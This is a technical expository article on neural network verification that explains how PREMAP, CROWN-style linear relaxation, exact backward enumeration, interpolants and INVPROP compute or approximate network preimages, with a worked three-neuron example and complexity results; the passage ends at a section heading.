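# Under-approximating neural network preimages with volume-guided refinement

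## Preimages, polytopes and linear bounds on a network

The preimage of a set of outputs under a neural network is the set of inputs that the network maps into that set. For example, if a network takes as input the relative position of two aircraft and outputs advice to a pilot, the preimage of the advice "climb" is the set of positions for which the network recommends climbing. Computing preimages is part of neural network verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about a trained network for whole regions of inputs, rather than testing inputs one at a time.

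Exact preimages can be computed only for small networks, so most methods approximate them with polytopes, which are bounded regions defined by finitely many linear inequalities. An under-approximation lies wholly inside the preimage, so every point in it has the output property. Since 2023 researchers have built under-approximations by bounding the network with linear functions, using the bounds to define a polytope, estimating how much of the preimage the polytope misses, and splitting the region where it misses most. A proof about inequalities shows that every returned point has the property, but a claim that these points make up, say, 90 per cent of the preimage by volume usually rests on random sampling. The main question about these methods is how far each claim can be trusted.

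### Which inputs have the property

Most verification tools decide a yes-or-no question about a region. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the canonical form, in which the task is to prove that $f(x) > 0$ for every input $x$ in a region $\mathcal{C}$, where $f$ is a network with a single output. The region is often a small neighbourhood of one image. A positive output then means that the correct label scores higher than some rival label, so a proof shows that no small disturbance of the image within the region lets the rival score higher. Many tools compute a lower bound on $f$ over the region. If the bound is positive, the property holds. If it is negative, the result is inconclusive, because the true minimum may be negative or the bound may be loose.

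Even a definite "no" from a verifier shows only that at least one bad input exists, whether the bad inputs fill a tiny corner of the region or nearly all of it. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. For one range of the pole's angular velocity, the verifier α,β-CROWN reported that the required property fails somewhere. The paper's own method, also called PREMAP, returned two polytopes in which the property provably holds. By a sampling estimate, these contain 94.9 per cent of all the inputs that satisfy the property. An earlier version of the work, *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023), is motivated by the need to know what proportion of inputs satisfy a property when not all of them do.

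Other uses depend more on where the inputs lie than on how many there are. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) observe that most verification bounds the outputs for a given set of inputs, while many applications need the inverse. They use the inverse to find safe regions for a control system and to detect inputs unlike those the network was trained for. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train a network to mark the states from which a controlled system, such as a small racing car, stays safe forever. The trained network can mistakenly mark a state that is already unsafe, or one whose successor leaves the marked set. Clement and colleagues approximate the whole set of mistaken states, which is a preimage, and draw training examples from it. The usual alternative,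 a gradient-based search for single failures, explores only a narrow neighbourhood of each starting point.

### Definitions, and a network small enough to solve by hand

A ReLU network alternates two operations. Each layer first forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and adds constants,

$$z^{(i)} = W^{(i)} a^{(i-1)} + b^{(i)},$$

and then applies $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$ to every entry of $z^{(i)}$, which gives the layer's outputs $a^{(i)}$. The last layer omits the ReLU. The number $z$ is the neuron's input and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ its output.

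The inputs under study come from a box $\mathcal{C}$, which allows each input coordinate to range over an interval of its own. The output set $O$ is a polyhedron, the set of all outputs $y$ that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities $c_i^\top y + d_i \ge 0$. (A polyhedron may extend to infinity; a polytope may not.) For a classifier with four classes, "class 1 wins" amounts to the three inequalities $y_1 - y_2 \ge 0$, $y_1 - y_3 \ge 0$ and $y_1 - y_4 \ge 0$. Because such inequalities are linear, one can append them to the network as one more layer, $g_i(x) = c_i^\top f(x) + d_i$, and the property becomes $g_i(x) \ge 0$ for every $i$. The preimage is then

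$$f_{\mathcal{C}}^{-1}(O) = \{x \in \mathcal{C} : f(x) \in O\}.$$

The PREMAP paper calls this the restricted preimage because it excludes inputs outside the box. Another line of work calls the task of finding it AllDNN-Verification. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) recall in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* that the exact task is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

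A network with one input and three ReLU neurons makes a convenient running example. Let $x$ range over $[-1, 1]$ and let

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) - 0.5, \qquad g = 0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h),$$

with the property $g \ge 0$. The first two neurons together compute the absolute value, since one of them outputs $|x|$ and the other outputs zero, so $h = |x| - 0.5$. The output $g$ stays at 0.3 as long as $|x| \le 0.5$. Beyond that it falls with slope one and reaches $-0.2$ at both ends of the interval, crossing zero at $|x| = 0.8$. The preimage is therefore $[-0.8, 0.8]$. Its length is 1.6 and the box has length 2, so 0.8 of all inputs have the property.

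An under-approximation of this preimage is any set contained in it, such as $[-0.6, 0.6]$. An over-approximation is any subset of the box that contains it, such as $[-0.9, 1]$. The interval $[0.5, 0.9]$ is neither. The choice between them depends on which kind of error is worse. Points from an under-approximation need no further check, so it suits cases where a machine will act on the answer directly. Clement and colleagues prefer over-approximations because they test every sampled state before they train on it. For them, a region that is too large only wastes some samples, whereas a missed region leaves mistakes in the certificate.

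A single polytope seldom fits a preimage well, because a polytope is convex and a preimage may have dents or come in several pieces. The methods therefore return a disjoint union of polytopes, meaning that no two overlap, so the total volume is the sum of the polytopes' volumes. In practice, neighbouring polytopes often share a face. For instance, Zhang and colleagues separate two polytopes by the constraints $x_2 - 0.5 \ge 0$ and $-x_2 + 0.5 \ge 0$, which both hold on the line $x_2 = 0.5$. A shared face has no volume, so it does not affect the sum.

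### Coverage ratio and proportion

Papers report the size of an approximation using two ratios that are easy to confuse. The proportion of a set is its volume divided by the volume of the input box. The coverage ratio is the set's volume divided by the volume of the true preimage. In the running example, the set $[-0.6, 0.6]$ has length 1.2, which is its volume in one dimension. Its proportion is $1.2/2 = 0.6$ and its coverage ratio is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. The set's proportion equals its coverage ratio times the proportion of the preimage, here $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$.

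The PREMAP paper reports the same three digits for two different quantities. It tests the method on VCAS, a family of nine small networks that advise pilots on avoiding a collision. In one experiment, the under-approximations reached an average coverage ratio of 0.908. In another, on a different box of flight situations, six polytopes filled 90.8 per cent of the box, and the paper concludes that the network advises "clear of conflict" in at least 90 per cent of those situations. The coverage ratio of 0.908 does not support that kind of conclusion. If the preimage occupied one per cent of the box, polytopes with that coverage ratio would fill only about 0.9 per cent of the box. Because a preimage is never larger than its box, however, an under-approximation that fills 90.8 per cent of the box also has a coverage ratio of at least 0.908.

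The denominators also differ in how accurately they are known. The volume of a box is the product of its edge lengths, but the volume of the preimage is unknown. Zhang and colleagues and Marzari and colleagues both estimate it from the share of random points in the box that have the property.

A quantitative property consists of an input region, an output set and a number $p$ between 0 and 1. It holds if the preimage of the output set makes up at least a fraction $p$ of the region's volume. With $p = 1$ this is ordinary verification, except that inputs outside the preimage are allowed if their total volume is zero. An algorithm that checks such properties is sound if the property holds whenever the algorithm answers "true". It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a correct answer.

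Under-approximations suit this task because their volume never exceeds the preimage's. In the running example, the property with $p = 0.7$ is true because the preimage has proportion 0.8. With only the under-approximation $[-0.6, 0.6]$, we can prove a proportion of 0.6, so we must answer "unknown" or find a larger set. An over-approximation, however, can overstate the proportion. The whole interval $[-1, 1]$ is a valid over-approximation, and if we mistook its size for the preimage's, we would conclude that the property holds everywhere.

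### Linear relaxation

If a network contained no ReLUs, it would be a linear function and the preimage of a polyhedron would be a single polytope. Linear relaxation approximates this case by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines, one below it and one above, that are valid bounds over the range of values the neuron's input can take.

Suppose a neuron's input $z$ lies between known bounds, $l \le z \le u$, for every $x$ in the box. There are three cases.

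- If $u \le 0$, the neuron is inactive. Its output is 0 on the whole box.
- If $l \ge 0$, the neuron is active. Its output equals $z$ on the whole box.
- If $l < 0 < u$, the neuron is unstable. Its output is 0 for some inputs and $z$ for others, and no single line describes it.

Inactive and active neurons are already linear and need no approximation. For an unstable neuron the two lines are

$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

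The upper line joins $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$, the two ends of the ReLU's graph. It is exact at both ends and least accurate at $z = 0$. For $l = -1$ and $u = 1$, it gives 0.5 there, while the true output is 0. The lower line passes through the origin with an adjustable slope $\alpha$. It is exact for negative $z$ when $\alpha = 0$ and for positive $z$ when $\alpha = 1$. Any slope in between is a compromise that is exact only at $z = 0$.

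*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) already used the upper line in its relaxation, along with two lower bounds, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge 0$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \ge z$. Together the three inequalities enclose a triangle, which is tighter than any pair of lines, but using it requires a linear programming solver, which becomes slow on large networks. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which keeps a single lower line per neuron and needs no solver. It could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

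CROWN sets $\alpha = 1$ when $u \ge |l|$ and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. This choice minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU, which is $\alpha l^2/2$ on the negative side plus $(1-\alpha)u^2/2$ on the positive side. The sum is linear in $\alpha$, so it is smallest at $\alpha = 1$ when $u^2 > l^2$ and at $\alpha = 0$ when $u^2 < l^2$. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) makes the slopes free parameters, one for each unstable neuron, and adjusts them with a gradient method. Every value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a correct bound, so a poor choice makes the bound looser but not unsound.

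What remains is to carry the lines through the whole network, and this works backwards from the output. Say the last layer computes $g = \sum_j w_j \mathrm{ReLU}(z_j) + b$ and the aim is a lower bound on $g$. Where the weight $w_j$ is positive, a smaller ReLU value makes $g$ smaller, so the lower line $\alpha_j z_j$ takes the place of the ReLU. Where $w_j$ is negative, a larger ReLU value makes $g$ smaller, and the upper line goes in. The result is a linear function of the inputs $z_j$. Each $z_j$ is in turn a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, so one substitutes again, collects the new coefficients, and lets their signs pick the lines for that layer. The procedure ends at the network's input. To get an upper bound, one swaps the roles of the two lines. For a network with several outputs the outcome is a pair of linear functions,

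$$\underline{A}x + \underline{b} \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \overline{A}x + \overline{b} \qquad \text{for all } x \in \mathcal{C}.$$

All of this requires the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. Ehlers computed initial bounds by interval arithmetic, which passes a lowest and a highest value from layer to layer. Xu and colleagues treat each neuron as the output of a shorter network and apply the same backward substitution to it.

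In the running example, interval arithmetic puts $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ each between 0 and 1, so $h$ lies between $-0.5$ and $1.5$. The upper bound is far too high because the two neurons can never both output 1. Backward substitution with equal lower slopes gives the exact range, $-0.5 \le h \le 0.5$. Both neurons have inputs between $-1$ and $1$, so their upper lines are $(x+1)/2$ and $(1-x)/2$, which sum to 1 and give $h \le 0.5$. The lower lines $\alpha_1 x$ and $-\alpha_2 x$ give $h \ge (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)x - 0.5$, which is $-0.5$ when $\alpha_1 = \alpha_2$. All three neurons in the example are unstable.

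### From linear bounds to polytopes

A verifier that faces the yes-or-no question takes the minimum of the lower linear function over the box, a single number, and has no further use for the function itself. Preimage methods keep the function. If $\underline{g}_i(x) \le g_i(x)$ on the box, then every $x$ in the box with $\underline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ for all $i$ also satisfies $g_i(x) \ge 0$ for all $i$. Those $x$ form a polytope, since linear inequalities cut it out of a box, and the polytope lies inside the preimage. The upper functions work the other way round. Wherever the property holds, $\overline{g}_i(x) \ge g_i(x) \ge 0$, so the inequalities $\overline{g}_i(x) \ge 0$ cut out a polytope that contains the preimage. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, write the two facts as a pair of implications:

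$$\underline{A}x + \underline{b} \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in O, \qquad f(x) \in O \;\Rightarrow\; \overline{A}x + \overline{b} \ge 0,$$

for $x$ in the box, with the bounds taken on the network that includes the appended layer. An under-approximation built from linear bounds owes its soundness to the implication on the left, and an over-approximation built from them owes its own to the implication on the right. No sampling enters into either.

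Zhang and colleagues illustrate both polytopes in the PREMAP paper with a network that assigns points of a 2-by-2 square to one of four parking lots. The true region of lot 1 is the unit square in the lower left corner. They obtain the lower bound $-4.12x_1 + x_2 + 2.98$ for the condition that lot 1 scores at least as high as lot 2. On the bottom edge of the square, this bound certifies points up to about $x_1 = 0.72$, and the corresponding upper bound, $-12.23x_1 - x_2 + 15.18$, rules out points beyond about $x_1 = 1.24$. Between these values on that edge, the two bounds don't determine which of the two lots scores higher.

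### An empty first bound

The running example fares worse. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ enters $g$ with a minus sign, a lower bound on $g$ calls for the upper line of the last neuron, which is $(h + 0.5)/2$. Substituting $h$ brings in the first two neurons, again with negative coefficients and hence with their upper lines:

$$g \;\ge\; 0.3 - \frac{h + 0.5}{2} \;=\; 0.3 - \frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)}{2} \;\ge\; 0.3 - \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{1-x}{2}\right) \;=\; -0.2.$$

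The bound is the constant $-0.2$. The inequality $-0.2 \ge 0$ has no solutions, so the polytope is empty and the bound certifies none of the inputs, although four fifths of them have the property.

The worst-case bound of $-0.2$ is the exact minimum of $g$, attained at $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. A perfect answer to the yes-or-no question can thus be a useless description of the preimage. Tuning $\alpha$ does not help, because the lower lines affect this calculation only through the value of $l$ for the last neuron, and the final bound is $-0.2$ whatever that value is.

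The choice of $\alpha$ does matter when bounding the preimage from outside. An upper bound on $g$ uses the lower lines, and CROWN's rule sets all three slopes to 1, which gives $g \le 0.8$ and excludes no inputs. Setting the second neuron's slope to 0 instead gives $g \le 0.8 - x$. This is a worse bound on the largest possible output, since it allows values up to 1.8, but it proves that no input above 0.8 has the property, and the preimage ends exactly there.

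No linear lower bound on the whole interval can certify any point, however tight the relaxation. Any linear function that stays below $g$ is at most $-0.2$ at both $x = -1$ and $x = 1$, so it is at most $-0.2$ everywhere in between. The same argument applies in any dimension. If a single output inequality fails at every corner of a box, then no linear lower bound on that box certifies any point inside it. This problem is not limited to toy networks. Zhang and colleagues report that in the early rounds of PREMAP the under-approximation was often empty on the control problems they tried. The remedy is to cut the box into smaller pieces and bound the network on each one separately. In the running example, a cut at $x = 0$ is enough to begin certifying points, because the property holds at $x = 0$, which is now an endpoint of both halves.

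## Exact preimages and why they do not scale

Cutting the input space wherever a ReLU input changes sign removes the approximation error. The network is linear on each of the resulting pieces, called activation regions, so the preimage within a region is a single polytope. The running example has four such regions, because its ReLU inputs change sign at $-0.5$, $0$ and $0.5$. An exact method finds the preimage within each region and returns the union.

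### Working backward through the layers

In 2020 Matoba and Fleuret, in *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, built this union from the output end. They start with the output set, written as $\{y : Cy + d \ge 0\}$, and apply one of two rules at each step. For a linear layer $y = Wx + b$, substitution gives

$$\{x : CWx + (Cb + d) \ge 0\},$$

which is again one polyhedron with the same number of inequalities. For a layer of $n$ ReLUs, they go through every sign pattern $\nu \in \{0,1\}^n$, where $\nu_j = 1$ stands for $z_j \ge 0$ and $\nu_j = 0$ for $z_j \le 0$. Within one pattern the layer multiplies $z$ by a diagonal matrix $D_\nu$ with the entries of $\nu$ on its diagonal, so the preimage of the polyhedron is

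$$\bigcup_{\nu} \{z : C D_\nu z + d \ge 0,\; z_j \ge 0 \text{ if } \nu_j = 1,\; z_j \le 0 \text{ if } \nu_j = 0\}.$$

The preimage of one polyhedron under a layer with $n$ ReLU neurons can consist of up to $2^n$ polyhedra. Since the preimage of a union is the union of the preimages, we can compute the preimage of each polyhedron separately under the preceding layer, but each may again split into many.

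In the running example the property is $0.3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(h) \ge 0$. The last neuron allows two cases, $0 \le h \le 0.3$ and $h \le 0$. Each splits into four at the first layer, where the two neurons receive $x$ and $-x$. The eight cases give these sets of inputs:

| Signs at the first layer | $h \ge 0$ | $h \le 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x \ge 0$, $-x \ge 0$ | empty | $\{0\}$ |
| $x \ge 0$, $-x \le 0$ | $[0.5, 0.8]$ | $[0, 0.5]$ |
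| $x \le 0$, $-x \ge 0$ | $[-0.8, -0.5]$ | $[-0.5, 0]$ |
| $x \le 0$, $-x \le 0$ | empty | $\{0\}$ |

Their union is $[-0.8, 0.8]$, the exact preimage, whereas a linear bound over the whole box certified nothing. Four of the eight cases contribute no length. The other four give adjoining intervals that could be written as one, but the method does not merge them.

The idea is older than ReLU networks. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, trace it to a 1999 paper by Maire, who approximated the smooth activation functions of the time with linear pieces and propagated polyhedra backward through the network. Forets and Schilling fill a small technical gap to extend the method to ReLUs, and they illustrate its use. They trained a network with two layers of three neurons to reproduce $x^2/20$ for $x$ between $-20$ and $20$, then computed which inputs give outputs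 between 100 and 105, far above anything in the training data. The true function takes those values at distances of 44.72 to 45.83 from zero, but the network's preimage was $[-80.88, -77.35]$ together with $[68.46, 71.48]$. Sampling could have found these intervals only by searching there, and nothing in the training data indicates where they are. They also found that the preimage of the outputs at or below zero is empty, which proves that the network never produces a negative number.

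Matoba and Fleuret intended exact preimages to help check whether two aircraft can come too close at any point in an encounter. Earlier work divided the space of positions into cells and followed every advisory that the network might give in each cell. A cell that straddles a decision boundary counts for several advisories, so the analysis includes manoeuvres the network would never recommend. Even with 200 divisions along each of three dimensions, about 1 per cent of the cells had corners with different advisories, and the error can build up over some 40 time steps. Exact preimages avoid this problem because they locate the boundary exactly. But the encounter plot in the paper comes from a network with only 16 neurons and about 96 per cent accuracy, chosen "for computational ease", whereas the earlier work used five layers of 25. Matoba and Fleuret also fixed the angle between the aircraft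 for the plot, which left two inputs.

### Sign patterns, regions and running times

A network with $k$ layers of $n$ ReLUs has $2^{kn}$ sign patterns. Forets and Schilling give this as the worst-case order of growth for the number of polyhedra. Most patterns usually impose contradictory constraints, as two of the eight did above. In experiments with many neurons per layer, Forets and Schilling found that most of the sets were empty. Matoba and Fleuret expect the computation needed in practice to depend on how many patterns can occur.

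With few inputs, that number is much smaller than $2^{kn}$. Each neuron in the first layer changes sign along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs), and $n$ hyperplanes cut a $d$-dimensional space into at most

$$\binom{n}{0} + \binom{n}{1} + \dots + \binom{n}{d}$$

regions. For fixed $d$ this grows like $n^d$, which is a polynomial. If there are at least as many inputs as neurons in the layer, the sum is $2^n$ and every pattern can occur.

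Matoba and Fleuret give no running times, but Zhang and colleagues later ran the exact method on two small tasks to compare it with PREMAP. The parking task uses a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons. The VCAS task uses networks with four inputs and one hidden layer of 21 neurons each, but the experiment in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) holds the intruder's climb rate at 30, so three inputs vary. The last two columns below give the averages Zhang and colleagues report, and the two columns before them follow from the network sizes.

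| Network | Neurons | Sign patterns | Regions, at most | Polytopes | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,136 | 13 | 3,175 |
| VCAS | 21 | 2,097,152 | 1,562 | 131 | 6,363 |

Each of the four exact preimages for parking had 7 to 20 polytopes and took 3,111 to 3,207 seconds to compute. PREMAP's under-approximations took about 1 second for parking and 11 seconds for VCAS.

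VCAS has one more neuron than the parking network, and the exact method took almost exactly twice as long. Dividing the time by the number of sign patterns gives 3.0 milliseconds per pattern in both cases, as expected if the program tries every pattern in turn, including the more than 99 per cent that cannot occur. If so, the 6,363 seconds went mostly on that search, and a program that moved from each activation region to its neighbours would visit at most 1,562 regions. The timings are therefore weak evidence that exact preimages are out of reach for networks of this size.

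The evidence is stronger for somewhat larger networks. Zhang and colleagues report that the exact method could not handle their control networks, the smallest of which have two layers of 64 neurons. Such a network has $2^{128}$ sign patterns, which would take about $10^{36}$ seconds to check at 3 milliseconds each. The cart-pole controller has four inputs, which limits the number of regions to about 460 billion. Checking that many at the same rate would still take more than 40 years. Trained networks may well have far fewer regions than the limit, but image classifiers have hundreds of inputs, which makes the limit much higher.

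### Simplifying after every layer

The pieces multiply because each layer splits the pieces produced by the layer after it. In 2019, Dathathri, Gao and Murray tried to prevent this in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation* by replacing the set at each layer with a simpler one before moving to the previous layer.

Dathathri and colleagues use interpolants, a tool from logic. If two statements $A$ and $B$ cannot both be true, an interpolant is a third statement that follows from $A$, contradicts $B$ and uses only the variables they share. At a given layer, let $p$ be the vector of values entering it. Statement $A$ is that the layer sends $p$ into the set already computed for the next layer. Dathathri and colleagues also run sample inputs through the network and, for those whose final output lies outside the target set, record the vectors entering this layer. Statement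 $B$ is that $p$ is one of these recorded vectors. An interpolant is then a union of polytopes that contains every $p$ satisfying $A$ and none of the recorded vectors. Repeating this layer by layer back to the input gives a proven over-approximation of the preimage. For an under-approximation, one runs the procedure on the complement of the output set and keeps the inputs outside the result.

The sets can be very simple. For a network with two layers of 10 neurons that sorts points into quadrants, the over-approximation of one quadrant used five polytopes and the under-approximation used two. For a cart-pole controller, two half-spaces were enough to contain the inputs that produce "left", and a controller based on them alone achieved a perfect score. Each cart-pole set took less than five minutes to compute.

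The step that takes the most computation is proving that the interpolant follows from $A$, because this requires a complete verifier for the layer. On networks with two to four hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons each, Dathathri and colleagues found that the running time grew exponentially with the width of the layers but almost linearly with their number. In the worst case, $k$ layers of $n$ neurons then involve roughly $k \cdot 2^n$ sign patterns instead of $2^{kn}$. For two layers of 10 neurons, that is 2,048 patterns instead of about a million. A single layer of 64 neurons is still a problem, because it can have up to $2^{64}$ patterns.

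The simplification also reduces precision, and the method does not measure by how much. An over-approximation is certain to exclude the sampled points with the wrong output, but between those points it may extend well beyond the preimage. Dathathri and colleagues checked the gap indirectly on a quadrant network with four layers of 16 neurons. For each of 50 points, they tested whether the network's output stays the same throughout a neighbourhood of the point. Using the inner and outer sets together, they could decide 49 of the 50 cases. This suggests a close fit on that task, but it does not provide a coverage ratio.

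### Why counting is hard

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the inputs that violate a property is #P-hard. Slow programs alone would not show that the problem is hard, because a better algorithm might avoid most of the empty patterns.

The class NP contains yes-or-no questions, such as whether a logical formula has a solution, meaning an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes it true. The class #P (read "sharp P") contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many solutions the formula has. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P, where "fast" means in time polynomial in the size of the input. Counting solutions is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists, because the count answers that question too. Counting can also be harder. If every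 clause of a formula has only two terms, a fast algorithm can decide whether a solution exists, but counting the solutions is #P-hard.

On a continuous box, volume takes the place of the count, and a short construction shows how a formula becomes a network. Give each variable $v_i$ an input $x_i$ between $-1$ and $1$, and read a positive input as "true". Replace "not" by a minus sign, "or" by a maximum and "and" by a minimum. The formula "($v_1$ or $v_2$) and (not $v_1$ or not $v_2$)" becomes

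$$g(x) = \min\big(\max(x_1, x_2),\; \max(-x_1, -x_2)\big).$$

ReLUs can compute this exactly, since $\max(a, b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$. Except on boundaries, which have no volume, $g(x) \ge 0$ holds exactly where the signs of the inputs solve the formula. Each solution corresponds to a block of the box with side length 1 and therefore volume 1, so the volume of the preimage equals the number of solutions, which is 2 here. An algorithm that computed such volumes exactly in polynomial time could count the solutions of any formula.

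An exact preimage can also require exponentially many polytopes, and this obstacle does not depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes. In the same example, the preimage of $g \ge 0$ consists of two opposite quarters of a square, which touch only at the centre, so a single polytope cannot represent it exactly. The formula is true when exactly one variable is true, and the analogous formula for $n$ variables is true when an odd number of them are true. A network can check this by combining the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, with a number of neurons proportional to $n$. Its preimage consists of $2^{n-1}$ blocks. A polytope inside the preimage cannot have volume in two of them, because by convexity it would also contain points from a block outside the preimage. With 30 inputs, any exact union therefore needs at least 536,870,912 polytopes. The volume is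 still easy to state, since the preimage fills half of the box.

Matoba and Fleuret conjectured that computing a preimage takes about as much computation as one verification. This may be true in the worst case, since their bound for verification is also exponential in the number of neurons, but it cannot hold for every network. In the example with 30 inputs, a single input with one positive coordinate is enough to show that the preimage is not empty, but printing the preimage would take hundreds of millions of steps.

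The hardness result concerns the worst case, and a trained controller may not resemble a network built from a difficult formula. The construction also needs one input per variable. With three or four inputs and a fixed number of layers, the number of regions grows only polynomially with layer width, so the result does not rule out computing exact preimages for such wide networks.

It also does not rule out good estimates. Random sampling can estimate the proportion of a preimage to within one percentage point, with high confidence, and the number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network. The same Verona group has since developed statistical methods based on sampling. Small preimages are harder to estimate. If a formula with 30 variables has one solution, its preimage fills about a billionth of the box, and a sample of ordinary size will almost certainly miss it. Guaranteeing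 an estimate within a factor of two of the true volume is NP-hard, because it requires distinguishing one solution from none.

### Models built to have exact preimages

All of these results concern networks that somebody has already trained. In September 2026 Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, proposed training a different kind of model, called TRIO, whose preimages have a simple formula. Its prediction is

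$$F(x) = \min_{r = 1, \dots, Q} \big[\beta_r + \phi_r(d_r(x))\big], \qquad d_r(x) = \sqrt{(x - c_r)^\top A_r (x - c_r)}.$$

Each of the $Q$ components has a centre $c_r$ and measures the distance $d_r$ from it, stretched in some directions by the matrix $A_r$. The function $\phi_r$ starts at zero and always increases, and it may be a neural network. Since $F(x)$ is a minimum, $F(x) \le g$ exactly when at least one of its terms is at most $g$. Since $\phi_r$ increases, term $r$ is at most $g$ exactly when $d_r(x) \le \phi_r^{-1}(g - \beta_r)$, provided that $\beta_r \le g$. This inequality describes an ellipsoid, so the preimage is a union of at most $Q$ ellipsoids. Finding it takes one inversion of a one-dimensional function per component.

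TRIO replaces the original network, so it cannot explain or certify a controller already in use. Its model has a single output, and the theorem covers only conditions of the form "at most $g$". A condition such as "class 1 scores higher than class 2" compares two outputs, so one would have to train a model to predict the difference directly. The ellipsoids may also overlap, in which case their volumes do not add up to the volume of the preimage. With this exact description, one can immediately check whether a point belongs to the preimage, but may still need to estimate the proportion of the box that the preimage fills.

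Hess and Feuerriegel state that "exact" refers to the learned model, not the function it imitates. If the two never differ by more than $\varepsilon$, the inputs with $F(x) \le g - \varepsilon$ form a true under-approximation for the original function. But a low average test error does not establish such a bound. In an experiment on a power grid with five inputs, Hess and Feuerriegel set the threshold using validation data and then checked the chosen designs in a simulator. All of them passed, which is good evidence about those designs but does not prove that the rest of the set would pass.

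If the target function has bounded slope, their theory guarantees an error that shrinks in proportion to $Q^{-1/d}$ for $Q$ components and $d$ inputs. Halving the guaranteed error takes $2^d$ times as many components, which is 4 times as many for two inputs and 32 times as many for five. The experiments cover only two and five inputs. With the 784 pixels of a small image, the guarantee would be of no practical use, although a trained model might do better.

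On a two-input test function, TRIO computed its preimage in 0.01 seconds. The overlap with the true set, measured as the area in both sets divided by the area in either, was 0.96. Hess and Feuerriegel also trained an ordinary ReLU network with the same number of parameters and ran PREMAP2, Björklund and colleagues' successor to PREMAP, on it. The certified part of that network's preimage reached a coverage ratio of 0.80 after 117 seconds and was no higher after 228. TRIO was faster, but the two methods solve different problems, since PREMAP2 had to analyse a network that was not designed to make its preimage easy to compute.

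## INVPROP in 2023: bounding the preimage from outside and taking the complement

When a trained network is too large for exact enumeration, one has to approximate the preimage from inside or outside. INVPROP ("inverse propagation"), which Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, computes over-approximations, which bound the preimage from outside. To get an under-approximation, one uses INVPROP to over-approximate the set of inputs that violate the property, then removes that region from the input box.

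### Half-spaces around the preimage

Take a direction $c$ and let $m$ be the smallest value of $c^\top x$ over the preimage. The preimage then lies in the half-space $c^\top x \ge m$, and the half-spaces for several directions together form a polytope that contains it. If $m$ is hard to compute, any smaller number will do, since it only moves the boundary further out. The task is therefore to find a lower bound on the solution of

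$$\min_x \; c^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x \in \mathcal{C}, \; f(x) \in O.$$

For two input dimensions, Kotha and colleagues use 40 directions spaced 9 degrees apart. For many input dimensions, they recommend two directions per coordinate, which produces a box.

Ordinary verification minimizes the network's output over a box of inputs. Here the objective is a linear function of the input, and the network is in the constraint, where standard bound propagation cannot handle it. The problem can be written exactly as a mixed-integer linear program, with an integer variable for each ReLU that records whether the neuron is active, but solving it is NP-complete. Replacing each ReLU with the three inequalities of Ehlers's triangle relaxation removes the integers and leaves a linear program, which is easier to solve. However, the triangles need bounds on every neuron, and tightening those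 bounds would take two further linear programs per neuron. INVPROP avoids the solver by working with the dual of the linear program.

### The output constraint as a penalty

Write the output set as $O = \{y : Hy + d \le 0\}$, which is the earlier form with the signs reversed. Choose a vector $\gamma$ with no negative entries. For every $x$ in the preimage, $\gamma^\top(Hf(x) + d)$ is at most zero, so

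$$c^\top x \;\ge\; c^\top x + \gamma^\top \big(Hf(x) + d\big).$$

The minimum of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a lower bound on $c^\top x$ over the preimage. The output constraint is now a penalty in the objective, weighted by $\gamma$. The right-hand side is the output of the original network with an added direct connection that carries $c^\top x$ from the input to the output, so backward substitution with linear relaxation applies to it directly.

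With $\gamma = 0$ the penalty vanishes and the bound is the edge of the box. Kotha and colleagues start $\gamma$ at a small positive value and improve it by gradient ascent, together with the slopes $\alpha$ of the lower lines. Every non-negative $\gamma$ and every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so if the search stops early, the polytope is larger but still sound. With the best values, the bound equals the optimum of the linear program.

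The same calculation can bound the input $z_j$ to any neuron, over the network inputs whose outputs lie in $O$. Replacing $c^\top x$ with $z_j$ gives the lower bound, and replacing it with $-z_j$ gives the upper bound. These bounds matter more than the final half-spaces, because tighter bounds on a ReLU's input allow a tighter relaxation of the ReLU.

### Why one sweep is not enough

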